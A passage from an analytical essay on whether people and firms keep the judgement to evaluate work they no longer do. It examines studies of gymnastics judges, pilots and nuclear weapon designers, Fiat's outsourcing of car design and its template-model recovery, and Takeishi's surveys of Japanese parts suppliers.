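A later experiment did not repeat the result. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, had 35 judges rate 21 gymnasts on the vault and tracked where the judges looked. Judges with a higher licence did better than judges with a lower one, but being able to perform the vault made no difference to the quality of their judging. Those who could perform it did, however, have gaze patterns similar to the highly licensed judges', with more attention to the gymnast's feet. Judges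 may therefore learn where to look either by doing the vault themselves or by training as judges.

### Marking other people's grammar

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave a more general reason to doubt that people can judge what they cannot do. They argued that the skills needed to produce a right answer are often the same ones needed to recognise it. People who lack those skills make mistakes and fail to notice them. As Ehrlinger (2008) explains, people choose the answers that seem most reasonable to them, so someone who is doing badly is likely to think they are doing fine.

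Kruger and Dunning's best-known finding, on how people rate themselves, has also drawn the strongest statistical criticism. In results discussed by Scientific American, the lowest-scoring quarter of students thought they had done better than 62% of test-takers. Students in the bottom quarter can beat only 12.5% on average, so they overestimated themselves by 49.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring quarter thought they had beaten 68% but beat 87.5% on average, underestimating themselves by 19.5 points.

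Much of this pattern would appear even if nobody had any insight. If every student guessed 65%, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 22.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether weak students are worse judges than strong ones. Discover also describes a 2006 paper by Burson and colleagues, who found that nearly everyone judges their own skill poorly and that skilled people sometimes judge theirs worse than novices do.

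But a buyer judges someone else's work. In another part of the 1999 research, students marked other students' grammar tests, and those who were poor at grammar marked less accurately. The criticism about percentiles does not apply to this result, and Ehrlinger cites another study in which poor performers had trouble telling other people's right answers from wrong ones.

The result is also what one would expect for grammar, because someone who does not know a rule can neither follow it nor notice when another person breaks it. But someone who does not know how to make a pepper grinder can still test whether it works. Kruger and Dunning's argument applies best where the judge can rely only on the knowledge needed to produce the answer. Even there, the judge needs the knowledge but not necessarily the practice, since a retired copy editor still knows the rules.

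### Pilots who stopped flying by hand

Airline pilots have the training and much of the experience, but computers now do a lot of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

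The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. (A flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make.) When they flew this way as they arrived at an airport, they left their course on one of 48 occasions and strayed too far from their altitude on five. When the autopilot was flying, there were no course errors and one altitude error. Neither difference was statistically significant.

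The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. None of them ever practised it, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Almost all could still tune the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the minimum height printed on their chart.

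Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. This part of the experiment comes closest to checking someone else's work, because the pilots had to decide whether to believe their instruments.

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 mentioned it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was off, 15 noticed and nine worked out what had happened. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

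So the pilots could still detect a fault, but they had more trouble finding its cause and dealing with it. A buyer who could only detect faults would still be able to send a part back, but would need to understand the cause and how to deal with it to help the supplier fix the part.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. But a 1971 experiment supports forgetting as an explanation. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a good standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had declined significantly.

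Manual skill can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand, found that fine control of the aircraft had worsened among pilots with little recent practice. Casner and colleagues had also seen some rustiness in manual flying. Still, mental skills seem to need more frequent use than manual ones.

Supervising might be enough to keep a skill in use. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and, during the airspeed failure, got more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who stop paying attention lose them. The correlations fit this, but they would also appear if attentive people were better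 pilots to begin with.

Pilots who said they occasionally trained to deal with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

### Weapon designers without tests

A pilot who misjudges an instrument soon finds out, but designers of nuclear weapons lost that kind of feedback when their governments stopped testing. Martz (2014) dates the last American test to 23 September 1992, after which Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, turned from designing weapons to maintaining them. Its designers still had to judge whether ageing weapons would work, but could no longer check by exploding one.

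The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this judgement rests partly on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. If testing ended and the experienced designers retired, their successors would have the documents and computer programs but not the experience of being proved right or wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons, or at least confidence in them, might in a sense be "uninvented".

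The first atomic bomb designers knew the physics but, before they started, badly misjudged how hard the engineering would be, according to a piece in The Independent. They expected the main difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

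Weapons scientists who wanted to keep testing made a similar argument. They said that experienced designers could manage for a while without tests, but that their judgement might decay in as little as three to five years. They cited the pause in testing between 1958 and 1961, which lasted only about three years and so cannot be evidence of what happens after five.

They also had an interest in the answer. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the Livermore laboratory's main product was nuclear tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly disagreed, telling Congress that remanufacturing weapons and relying on experienced designers' judgement could keep the stockpile reliable. His approach addresses the worry about forgetting, at least for a time, but not what happens once those designers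 are gone.

The argument is hard to settle, because the best way to check whether the designers' judgement is still good would be to test a weapon. The case shows why experts fear losing judgement when they stop getting test results, but it does not measure any loss. A firm that outsources a part is usually in a better position, because it can still see whether the part fails in use.

### From people to firms

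The studies suggest that doing the work matters less for following and questioning a technical argument than for reading slight early signs of trouble or tracing a fault to its cause. Collins learned to follow and question such arguments without doing the work himself, as long as he kept in touch with the field. The evidence on early signs is mixed, and the evidence on tracing faults comes mainly from one small group of pilots. For work with fixed rules and trained judges, such as gymnastics, experience of doing it may add little.

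A firm has options an individual lacks. It can hire someone who has done the work elsewhere, or put a former designer, a tester and a buyer on the same team. It can also send its engineers to spend time with practitioners, as Collins did. But Collins and Evans say only individuals can rely on talk alone. A community needs some members who do the work, or its language gradually stops matching the practice it describes.

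If the only practitioners are at the supplier, the buyer's engineers will learn to see the part as the supplier does. They may discuss the part fluently and still miss a weakness that the supplier has overlooked or prefers not to mention. Talking to several suppliers, or to people who have left them, would reduce this risk.

A firm can also lose its judgement because people leave, even if nobody forgets anything. When a carmaker stops designing a part, its engineers at first resemble the pilots, and the endoscopists and programmers who begin to hand work to AI, in that they have done the work and may slowly forget how. But if a tenth of the engineers leave each year and their replacements never design the part, fewer than half of those with experience remain after seven years, and about one in eight after twenty. Tests of individual memory would not detect this loss.

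Most research on organisational forgetting doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how well firms do work rather than how well they judge it. A typical study tracks how many hours of labour a factory needs to build each ship or aircraft, and whether the number rises after a break in production. But a shipyard may become slower and still inspect hulls as well as it ever did, or keep its speed after losing the people who would have noticed a flaw in a new design.

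## What happened when carmakers' engineers stopped designing parts?

Fiat is the best-documented case of a carmaker whose engineers stopped designing most parts and then struggled to direct the people who did. Becker and Zirpoli's *Beyond product architecture* (2011) draws on 77 interviews they held at 18 companies between 1997 and 2008. They spoke to Fiat's managers and engineers, staff at its two research centres, and 16 of its main suppliers, so they heard about the same projects from both Fiat and its suppliers. Fiat had once done nearly all its own design. Within 10 to 15 years, it outsourced more design work than almost any other carmaker and then took much of it back.

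### How suppliers came to design most of a Fiat

In the late 1980s, Fiat bought parts from more than 3,000 suppliers, mostly small companies that rarely designed the parts they made. These details come from MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, which calls the carmaker "Alpha". It is evidently Fiat, because Zirpoli and Becker, who wrote the article, cite it when they discuss Fiat's problems. The company began shifting design work to suppliers in the early 1990s and by the mid-1990s was outsourcing the design of complete systems such as dashboards and seats.

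Fiat wanted to tie up less money in research and development. It also wanted its suppliers' latest knowledge, especially of electronics, which lay outside carmakers' traditional skills. Its managers hoped for more flexibility, faster and cheaper development, and better cars.

According to Becker and Zirpoli's *Organising new product development*, Fiat aimed at the beginning of the 1990s to have suppliers do up to 85% of the design work. It seems to have reached that goal, since Zirpoli and Becker's *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* reports that by the end of the decade suppliers were engineering up to 85% of the components in a new model, measured by value. The figure includes suppliers that Fiat owned, such as the electronics maker Magneti Marelli, so some of this knowledge stayed within the wider group. Becker and Zirpoli's 2011 paper puts Fiat's own share before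 the change at 25–30% of components and systems, which would leave 70–75% for suppliers.

Fiat outsourced systems including brakes, airbags, seat belts, door seals, air conditioning and dashboards. The two accounts differ on whether it outsourced suspensions. Fiat kept engine development, most assembly work and the decision about how to divide the car into systems. It divided every model in much the same way, so its engineers did not design a dashboard for any car.

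Fiat's managers thought this was safe because they saw the company as a "systems integrator", whose main skill was architectural knowledge and which could leave component knowledge to its suppliers. Many management scholars were giving similar advice at the time. Architectural knowledge also resembles the general skill of system engineering that Fine and Whitney hoped would be enough. Leaving components to suppliers works best for a modular product, and Fiat assumed that a car was more modular than it was.

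In 1996 the company reorganised its engineers to suit this plan. It divided the car into 105 systems and gave a new unit the job of developing components in advance. The team responsible for a new model then had only to fit the finished systems into the car, an arrangement one manager called "a sort of relay race". But the unit passed about 80% of the components to suppliers, so most of what the team received came from outside the company.

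### From vague specifications to late cars

About 3,200 people worked on Fiat's new-car projects. Suppliers' engineers designed most of the systems, while Fiat's engineers mainly managed the projects. Becker and Zirpoli found that Fiat's engineers had only a very vague idea of how to design the components they had to combine.

The trouble began early in each project, when Fiat had to specify what every system should do. Engineers without design experience wrote specifications that were unclear or incomplete, and they sometimes asked for too much, as the machine-tool buyer with the impossible tolerances had. Zirpoli and Becker mention components that Fiat specified to perform better than the car needed, which raised costs.

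Control then passed to the suppliers. When a specification left a question open, usually only the supplier's engineers knew enough to answer it. They ended up guiding how their system would work with the rest of the car, and their influence often extended well beyond the parts they had designed. One of them told Becker and Zirpoli that someone who had never designed a complex component could not "really control what we do".

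Many of the resulting faults became apparent only when the systems had to work together. The car would miss a performance target, and suppliers would have to redesign their parts. Fiat had to coordinate these changes across several companies and negotiate over who would pay for them. Projects ran late and over budget, which Becker and Zirpoli consider a major reason the cars had difficulty breaking even.

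A lack of design experience may not explain all of this. In their earlier paper, Becker and Zirpoli describe a conflict inside Fiat over the choice of suppliers. The component unit seemed to have the technical and marketing skills to deal with suppliers, but the purchasing department had more power, and its job was to lower prices while improving quality. In 2000, Fiat agreed to merge its purchasing with General Motors's in a joint company. So even engineers who could judge suppliers well might have had to work with bad ones.

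### The cars mostly met their targets

Fiat had usually fixed the performance problems by the time a car went on sale. Becker and Zirpoli therefore distinguish how well a car performs from how much time and money its development takes. The outsourcing mainly increased development time and cost.

Fiat had therefore kept some of its judgement. It could still tell that a car was missing its targets, and it could get the faults put right, though at a cost. But it had become worse at saying clearly at the start what it wanted and at spotting a bad design before anyone built it. Similarly, nearly all the airline pilots noticed a failed instrument, but many had trouble with what came next. The difference between checking and finding also helps explain Fiat's case. Engineers can check a finished car by driving it and measuring what it does, but to find a fault in a drawing they have to imagine the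 car.

Becker and Zirpoli do not say how many redesigns there were or what they cost, so it is hard to judge how serious the damage was. Fiat's market share was falling in the early 2000s, its range of models was shrinking, and it came close to bankruptcy in 2004. But Becker and Zirpoli call the roots of its problems complex, and their evidence does not separate the effect of outsourcing from that of, say, having too few new models. The falling market share is also a little hard to reconcile with their statement that the cars were eventually successful.

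### Experts outside the project teams

While the project teams were struggling, Fiat still had engineers at its research centres who understood the components in depth and followed the long-term development of the outsourced systems. Becker and Zirpoli think some of them could have guided the suppliers. Anyone who had listed what Fiat's employees knew would have concluded that the company had kept its component knowledge.

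That knowledge did not reach the projects. Becker and Zirpoli argue that this is because much of the knowledge a project needs is tacit and specific to the car being designed. Someone may know how an on-board computer works but be unable to tell its supplier how to make it work with the rest of a particular model. In their view, people learn such things only by designing parts for real cars.

A simpler possibility is that the experts were not on the project teams. Zirpoli and Becker report that Fiat's main research centre became less central to the company's research and development during the 1990s and began outsourcing some of its own work. If the experts' absence was the problem, Fiat could have solved much of it by moving some of them onto the teams. But if they lacked tacit knowledge, they would have had to design something for a real car before they could be much help. Fiat later both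 moved people and resumed designing, so its recovery doesn't show which explanation is right.

Fiat also put its own engineers and its suppliers' engineers in joint teams at the same site, but this did not prevent the problems. Zirpoli and Becker point out that engineers who are busy managing a project may never have a deep technical discussion with the people sitting next to them. The teams may therefore have had few of the conversations that build interactional expertise, the kind that Collins gained by talking to physicists. Their failure is evidence that sharing an office is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence against learning from conversation.

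### Taking design back

Fiat began to consider reversing its policy of outsourcing design around 2000. It hired people with the knowledge it had lost and moved staff more often between its research centres, its engineering department and Magneti Marelli. The outsourced share of design fell from 85% to about 50%.

Fiat could not fully return to designing its own parts, because it needed more new models and did not have enough engineers to design every important system for each of them. A manager told Becker and Zirpoli that the company should have brought its lost skills back in-house but had "no money and no time".

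In 2005, after appointing a new chief executive and chief technology officer, Fiat found a way to decide which components should get its engineers' limited time. It considered how much a component affected the qualities customers cared about most, such as comfort or handling, and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car. Zirpoli and Becker give an example of each of the four possible combinations.

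| | Little effect on what customers value most | Large effect on what customers value most |
|---|---|---|
| **Interacts little with the rest of the car** | The supplier designs it from a broad specification (air conditioning) | The supplier designs it from a very detailed specification (brakes) |
| **Interacts strongly with the rest of the car** | Fiat and the supplier design it together, and the supplier holds the component knowledge (safety system) | Fiat designs it (suspension) |

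The arrangement for brakes looks the most fragile. Fiat was to leave the design to a supplier and write a very detailed specification, although its engineers had been writing specifications badly. They would have to acquire the knowledge to write a good one.

Fiat responded by designing the key systems itself on some cars but not on others. In each market segment, such as small cars or sports cars, it chose one "template" model. Its own engineers took charge of all the most important systems in that car and of making them work together. Fiat sold the template like any other car, but also used it as a source of standard solutions, such as the layout of a small car's suspension, for later models in the segment, called derivatives. Engineers reused the template's parts in these models or scaled its solutions up or down. Suppliers did most of the work on derivatives, and Fiat could outsource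 the development of an entire derivative to an engineering firm.

Fiat's engineers went from designing the same few systems on every car to designing nearly all the key systems on a few cars. Which systems were key depended on the customer. Fiat designed the suspension for its sports-car template but not for its small, fuel-efficient one, because people buy sports cars partly for how they handle. Suppliers still took part in the templates, and under a new type of contract Fiat paid them to teach it specific things as well as for engineering hours. Becker and Zirpoli conclude that a firm has to do the work to learn, "but not always".

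In 2007, Fiat's chief technology officer told Becker and Zirpoli that engineers on template projects knew more about components than the average Fiat engineer, because they had developed the key systems themselves. His explanation may be right, but a company short of skilled engineers would also tend to put its best ones on its most important projects, so these engineers may have known more to begin with. More usefully, Becker and Zirpoli report that Fiat became able to write better and more detailed specifications for both templates and derivatives. If so, designing a system once helped Fiat's engineers buy similar systems later.

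The process had drawbacks. It depended on finding engineering firms that could develop a whole car, and Fiat had to give them solutions that might leak to competitors. It also froze those solutions until the next template, so a late derivative could go on sale with dated technology.

### Did the templates work?

Becker and Zirpoli report that Fiat cut the development time of some projects from 26 months to 18, and in some cases to 15. These are large improvements, but several other things changed in the same years.

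One was computer simulation. Over about ten years, the number of prototypes that Fiat built for a new vehicle fell from 215 to 24. Becker and Zirpoli argue that simulation worked well for derivatives because engineers had already tested the systems thoroughly on the template. Still, building 191 fewer prototypes would presumably have saved time however Fiat divided the work. Fiat also planned to cut its product platforms, the sets of basic structures and systems shared by several models, from 19 in 2006 to six in 2012.

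Another was the work that Fiat had already brought back. Becker and Zirpoli present the template process as a way to rebuild skills without taking design in-house. But the outsourced share fell from 85% to 50%, so Fiat's own share more than tripled. They attribute that change to the hiring and staff rotation, which they describe before the templates.

The comparison between particular cars is also of limited help. Zirpoli and Becker compare the Fiat Bravo, which took 18 months to develop, with the Fiat Stilo, which took 26 and which they call the Bravo's template. But the Stilo went on sale in 2001, four years before Fiat found its new system, so the company must have developed it when outsourcing was near its peak. A car that reuses its predecessor's solutions should be quicker to develop, whoever designed the predecessor. The Alfa Romeo Giulietta, the next template in that segment, would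 make a better test. Zirpoli and Becker report that development costs rose again with the Giulietta because it was a template, but the lead times they quote are for derivatives.

Fiat's projects improved after its engineers went back to designing, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from that change. The case is better evidence on Fine and Whitney's question of whether a firm that gives up an ability can regain it. Fiat did, at least in part. It took about five years to get from the first thoughts of a reversal to the template process, and the company nearly went bankrupt in that time. It also relied on knowledge that had survived in its research centres, at Magneti Marelli, among its suppliers and in the job market. Regaining the ability would have been harder for a firm whose suppliers were unwilling to teach, in an industry where few other people knew the work.

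A richer company can start regaining knowledge earlier. Takeishi, citing Fine and Whitney, writes that Toyota had long depended on its affiliated supplier Denso for knowledge of electronics. As electronics became more important, Toyota began developing such systems itself to regain that knowledge. But Zirpoli and Becker write that Toyota never became dependent on its suppliers' knowledge. If Takeishi is right, even Toyota, the industry's usual model of good outsourcing, lost some component knowledge and had to rebuild it.

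### How suppliers rated their customers

Fiat was an extreme case. Fujimoto, Matsuo and Takeishi (1999), in *Diffusion and Changes of Automobile Parts Procurement Practices*, surveyed Japanese firms that supplied parts directly to carmakers, and 153 replied. The suppliers rated how much their main customer knew about the component, from 1 ("not very much") to 5 ("very much"). Takeishi reports the average scores by who had designed the part.

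| Who designed the part | Number of suppliers | Component knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| The carmaker did the basic design and the supplier the detail (black-box sourcing) | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| The supplier | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

Suppliers rated a carmaker's knowledge lower when it did less of the design. Their ratings of component knowledge were 0.63 points lower under black-box sourcing than where the carmaker designed the part, and their ratings of architectural knowledge were 0.33 points lower. Takeishi gives an overall average of 3.78 for architectural knowledge, but the three groups' scores and sizes imply about 3.89, so one of the figures is probably wrong and the architectural gap may be larger.

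Suppliers still thought their black-box customers knew a fair amount about the part, and rated them well above the middle of the scale. The lowest scores came from only six suppliers, so if one of them had rated its customer two points higher, the group's average would have risen by a third of a point.

Takeishi takes the scores as evidence that carmakers' knowledge tends to decline as they shift engineering to suppliers. But the survey compared different parts at one moment rather than following carmakers over time. Carmakers may instead have outsourced the parts they already understood least. One supplier's sales manager told Takeishi about a carmaker that fits this explanation. It had recently begun to rely on the supplier to design a component and could not properly evaluate it. But the carmaker had "always lagged behind" its leading rivals in adopting new versions of the component, so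 the recent change can't have caused its weakness.

The ratings are also biased toward companies that draw their own parts. A company that has drawn a part knows that part, so it is almost guaranteed a high score in the first row, but that score does not show that it could judge somebody else's drawing. Suppliers that designed everything themselves may also have been harder to impress, because they knew more about the part than a supplier working from the customer's drawings.

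The pattern may still hold. It is what one would expect if designing a part maintains knowledge of it, and suppliers who deal with a carmaker's engineers every day are well placed to notice what those engineers don't know. In a separate survey of 45 projects, Takeishi also found that this kind of knowledge was associated with better designs. But a carmaker cannot use the scores to work out how much it would lose by outsourcing a part that it understands well today.

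### How soon does the knowledge go?

Becker and Zirpoli write that, as Fiat lost the ability to design the systems it outsourced, its knowledge "soon had shrunk" to cover only the work it still did. How soon matters to any firm considering outsourcing its own design work. A loss within two years would affect the first outsourced project, while one that took fifteen years would leave the firm plenty of time to notice and respond.

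No one measured how long Fiat took to lose its skills. It began outsourcing design in the early 1990s and greatly increased its outsourcing from 1996. It was considering a reversal by around 2000, and in 2006 its managers spoke of skills they had lost. The loss could have taken three years or ten and still fit these dates.

Becker and Zirpoli based their 2003 paper on interviews from 1998 to 2001, before Fiat changed course. They concluded that Fiat appeared to be in danger of hollowing out its knowledge, and they expected serious consequences in the medium and long term. They inferred this from how Fiat had organised its engineers and did not test what those engineers knew. Later events bore them out, although they also conducted the later interviews themselves.

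The most vivid testimony about lost skills dates from 2006 and 2007, when Fiat had new leaders and a new system. People introducing a new way of working have some reason to blame the old one, and anyone explaining a near-bankruptcy in hindsight is likely to make the causes seem clearer than they were. But the suppliers' engineers, who had less reason to defend Fiat's new policy, described the same weakness.

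The spread of electronics through cars in the same years makes the timing even harder to establish. Electronics tied a car's systems more closely together, so Fiat's engineers might have struggled even if they had forgotten nothing. Fiat's managers distinguished skills the company had once had from new ones, such as electronics, that it needed to acquire. People were also leaving. MIT Sloan Management Review describes internal engineering teams that became smaller as well as less up to date. Forgetting, departures and new technology would all have led to vague specifications, but at different speeds.

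Only one person in these studies said roughly how long the loss took. An engineer at a Japanese carmaker told Takeishi that the company had handed the design of some components to suppliers. For a few years it generally got very good designs. Then, as its own engineers' knowledge "faded away", quality no longer seemed to improve as much as expected. The engineer thought the best designs came when both the carmaker and the supplier knew a great deal.

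This plausibly explains why outsourcing can look better at first than it turns out to be. In the early years, the carmaker has both the supplier's skill and its own engineers, who still remember how to design the part and can question what the supplier proposes. Once the carmaker no longer has such engineers, the designs may stop improving. A car project takes 26 months, so "a few years" covers only one or two projects.

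But this is one engineer's memory, and it concerns designs that failed to improve, not designs that got worse. They may have failed to improve because a specialist who takes over a part makes the obvious improvements first and then finds further ones harder, even if nobody at the carmaker has forgotten anything. Carmakers also don't all lose knowledge at the same rate, since Takeishi found that some knew considerably more about a component than competitors who bought it from the same supplier.

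If the engineer is right, though, a firm could easily check for the loss too early. After two or three years, it would see good designs and lower costs, and might reasonably conclude that its engineers could still judge the work. That could be true at the time, because most of them would have designed the part themselves.

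## Is it enough to know how the parts fit together?

Fiat's managers thought architectural knowledge was enough. Their projects were late and expensive, which is evidence against this view, but the experience of one troubled company can't refute it, and there is a good argument for it.

### The argument for keeping only the architecture

Nobody can know everything about a complicated product, so engineers divide it into parts that different people can work on separately. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) trace this idea to Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten pieces and then joins them. When something interrupts him, he loses only a little work, so he finishes his watches in a fraction of the time his rival Tempus needs.

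In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module, or self-contained part, should hide a design decision from the people working on other modules. They need to know how to connect to the module, but not how it works inside.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark built a theory of design on this principle in 2000. As Becker and Zirpoli summarise it, the knowledge that everyone must share consists of "design rules", which cover the product's architecture, interfaces, assembly procedures and testing standards. If the rules are complete, they amount to a specification for every part, and a firm could write and enforce them while knowing little about how any part works inside.

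Sanchez and Mahoney (1996) applied the same reasoning to companies in *Modularity, flexibility, and knowledge management in product and organization design*. Engineers usually let interfaces change while they develop the parts, so managers have to keep everyone's work consistent. Sanchez and Mahoney argue that a firm needs much less of this management if it fully specifies the interfaces first and then doesn't change them. Its suppliers can also work at the same time without consulting one another.

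The resulting company is the "systems integrator" Fiat's managers had in mind. In 2005, Hobday, Davies and Prencipe described such companies as moving away from detailed control over components.

The computer industry is the standard example. After IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system, specialised firms entered the industry to make individual modules. Someone assembling a computer today can buy a memory chip made to a published standard, test it and reject it if it fails, without knowing how to make one. If most products were like this, the general skill Fine and Whitney describe, of dividing up products and stating requirements, would be enough.

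### "Merely a copy"

Henderson and Clark think architectural knowledge is less safe to rely on than it looks, because a firm can have it without anyone thinking about it. Once an industry has settled on a basic design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and work on improving the parts. They still use what they learned about the links between parts, but out of habit.

A maker of room fans, for instance, may have its motor and blade designers meet every week because the two parts affect each other. The control designers learn to ask about the motor's torque but not its materials. Engineers who want a quieter fan start with the motor and its housing, because that worked last time. These habits save a lot of effort, and people can follow them without remembering the reasons for them.

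Problems arise when the links between the parts change but the parts stay much the same. The motor and blade designers still meet every week, but may now be discussing the wrong things. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers used their traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new high-strength steel that was thinner and lighter. In tests, the bonnet shook with the engine's vibration. The methods had worked well with ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why, so nobody could have predicted when they would fail.

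Henderson and Clark's main example is the aligner, a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Early aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Later "proximity" aligners left a small gap between them.

The two machines had nearly the same parts, including a mechanism for setting the gap. In a contact aligner, this mechanism only separated the mask from the wafer while the operator lined them up, so its precision hardly mattered. In a proximity aligner, it had to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer and at the right distance while the light was on. How well it did this depended on both its own design and how engineers had connected it to the rest of the machine.

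In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners. That year it released the first aligner that could also work with a gap, using a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. Customers complained that the gap was inaccurate. Kasper blamed errors in the customers' own processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with its contact machines, and spent little time on the mechanism.

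Canon then introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A team at Kasper examined it using the criteria Kasper had developed for contact aligners, and called it "merely a copy" of their own machine. Canon took 67% of all proximity aligner sales up to 1986, while Kasper, which left the industry in 1981, took 8%.

Kasper had other problems, including frequent changes of management and difficulty with high-volume manufacturing. But its evaluation of Canon's machine was a clear failure of judgement by people whose company designed aligners. They had the whole machine in front of them and did not think the important difference was worth looking at. Years later another American firm, GCA, also dismissed a better machine from Nikon as a copy of its own.

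So a firm that does the work can still misjudge it. The case is more worrying for a firm that plans to keep only architectural knowledge, because Kasper went wrong by relying on that knowledge. Kasper at least had designers who could have studied the new mechanism if they had realised that it mattered.

Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether organisations divide their work along the same lines as their products. Of the 64 that assessed firms' performance, five described firms that concentrated on the current architecture and were unprepared for a new one. One of those five traced the grounding of two aircraft fleets to design flaws that arose because companies had kept working relationships formed around an older design.

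### Forty-five component projects

Takeishi tried to measure how much each kind of knowledge matters. In 1997 he surveyed nine Japanese suppliers about 45 recent black-box projects, one for each of a supplier's major customers. The person in charge of each project, such as its chief engineer, filled in the questionnaire.

The suppliers rated the knowledge of the carmaker's engineers relative to their own, from 1 ("much lower") through 3 ("about the same") to 5 ("much higher"). Fifteen questions covered component knowledge, such as the part's materials, core technology and manufacturing costs. Three covered architectural knowledge, which included how the part physically fit with other parts, how it worked with them, and how easily the carmaker could install it.

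The suppliers also rated the finished part on 13 qualities, including performance, cost, weight, durability and fit with other parts. For each quality, they rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale and compared the part with those in competing cars on a six-point scale. Takeishi averaged these ratings to get a score for design quality.

He then estimated how design quality varied with each kind of knowledge, controlling for how often the two companies met, how early they tackled problems together, how much the supplier depended on the carmaker for sales, and several other factors. Across all 45 projects, one extra point of architectural knowledge was associated with 0.173 extra points of design quality. One extra point of component knowledge was associated with 0.115 extra points, which was not statistically significant.

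This is roughly what the advocates of systems integration would expect. The supplier already understands the part, so the carmaker adds little by understanding it too. But the supplier doesn't know the rest of the car. One supplier's sales manager told Takeishi that some carmakers got better parts than others because they knew more about making components work together.

The result changed when Takeishi separated out projects in which the supplier used a technology that was new to it, either in the part or in the manufacturing process. In his last model, the effect of one extra point of knowledge is

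component knowledge: 0.019 + 0.683 × newness

architectural knowledge: 0.092 + 0.579 × newness.

If newness is 0 for an ordinary project and 1 for a new one, component knowledge has almost no effect on ordinary projects (0.019) and a large effect on new ones (0.702). The effect of architectural knowledge rises from 0.092 to 0.671, so it is larger than that of component knowledge on ordinary projects and slightly smaller on new ones. Takeishi concluded that a carmaker can leave component knowledge to the supplier when the technology is established but needs both kinds of knowledge when it is new.

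These figures are too simple, because Takeishi adjusted every variable by the supplier's average. For newness, he presumably subtracted the average. If one of a supplier's five projects was new, the supplier's average newness was 0.2, so the new project scores 0.8 and the others −0.2. If two were new, the new projects score 0.6 and the others −0.4.

| Project | Newness score | Effect of component knowledge | Effect of architectural knowledge |
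|---|---|---|---|
| New, one of five new | 0.8 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| Ordinary, one of five new | −0.2 | −0.118 | −0.024 |
| New, two of five new | 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Ordinary, two of five new | −0.4 | −0.254 | −0.140 |

On new projects, the two kinds of knowledge now have almost the same effect, and which is larger depends on how many of the supplier's other projects were new. They are equal at a newness score of 0.70. On ordinary projects, both effects are slightly negative, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that knowledge does harm.

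The adjustment compares each customer's project only with the same supplier's other projects. This prevents an excellent supplier, or one that rates everybody generously, from distorting the results. But it also means that if all of a supplier's projects used new technology, each would get a newness score of zero.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The extra effect of component knowledge on new projects (0.683) is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the extra effect of architectural knowledge (0.579) is not significant even at that level. The difference between them is 0.104, while their standard errors are 0.352 and 0.476. The model therefore gives no good reason to think that new technology raises the value of one kind more than the other. Takeishi's evidence is firmer when he combines the two kinds into one measure, whose extra effect on new projects is significant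 at the 5% level.

The ratings also all came from suppliers, and the same person usually judged both the carmaker's knowledge and the quality of the part. An engineer who enjoyed a project may have rated both highly, and one who resented a customer may have marked both down. Takeishi then had someone senior at each supplier check for strange answers, which would catch gross errors but not this bias.

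The study suggests that the carmaker's knowledge matters most when the technology is new, and it provides no evidence that architectural knowledge alone is enough in that case.

Takeishi's interviews raise another difficulty for a firm that wants to keep only architectural knowledge. Carmakers built this knowledge by having engineers design several types of component in turn, which taught them how the parts affect each other. A firm that has stopped designing components would need another way to teach this to new engineers.

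### The catalytic converter

The catalytic converter, which cleans an engine's exhaust, helps explain why new technology has this effect. Becker and Zirpoli, drawing partly on an interview with an industry expert, describe how carmakers' engineers once designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust system one after another, with a separate group for each. The converter came near the end. A carmaker could tell a supplier what the converter had to do and let the supplier optimize it in isolation, so knowing how to design one was not especially useful to the carmaker.

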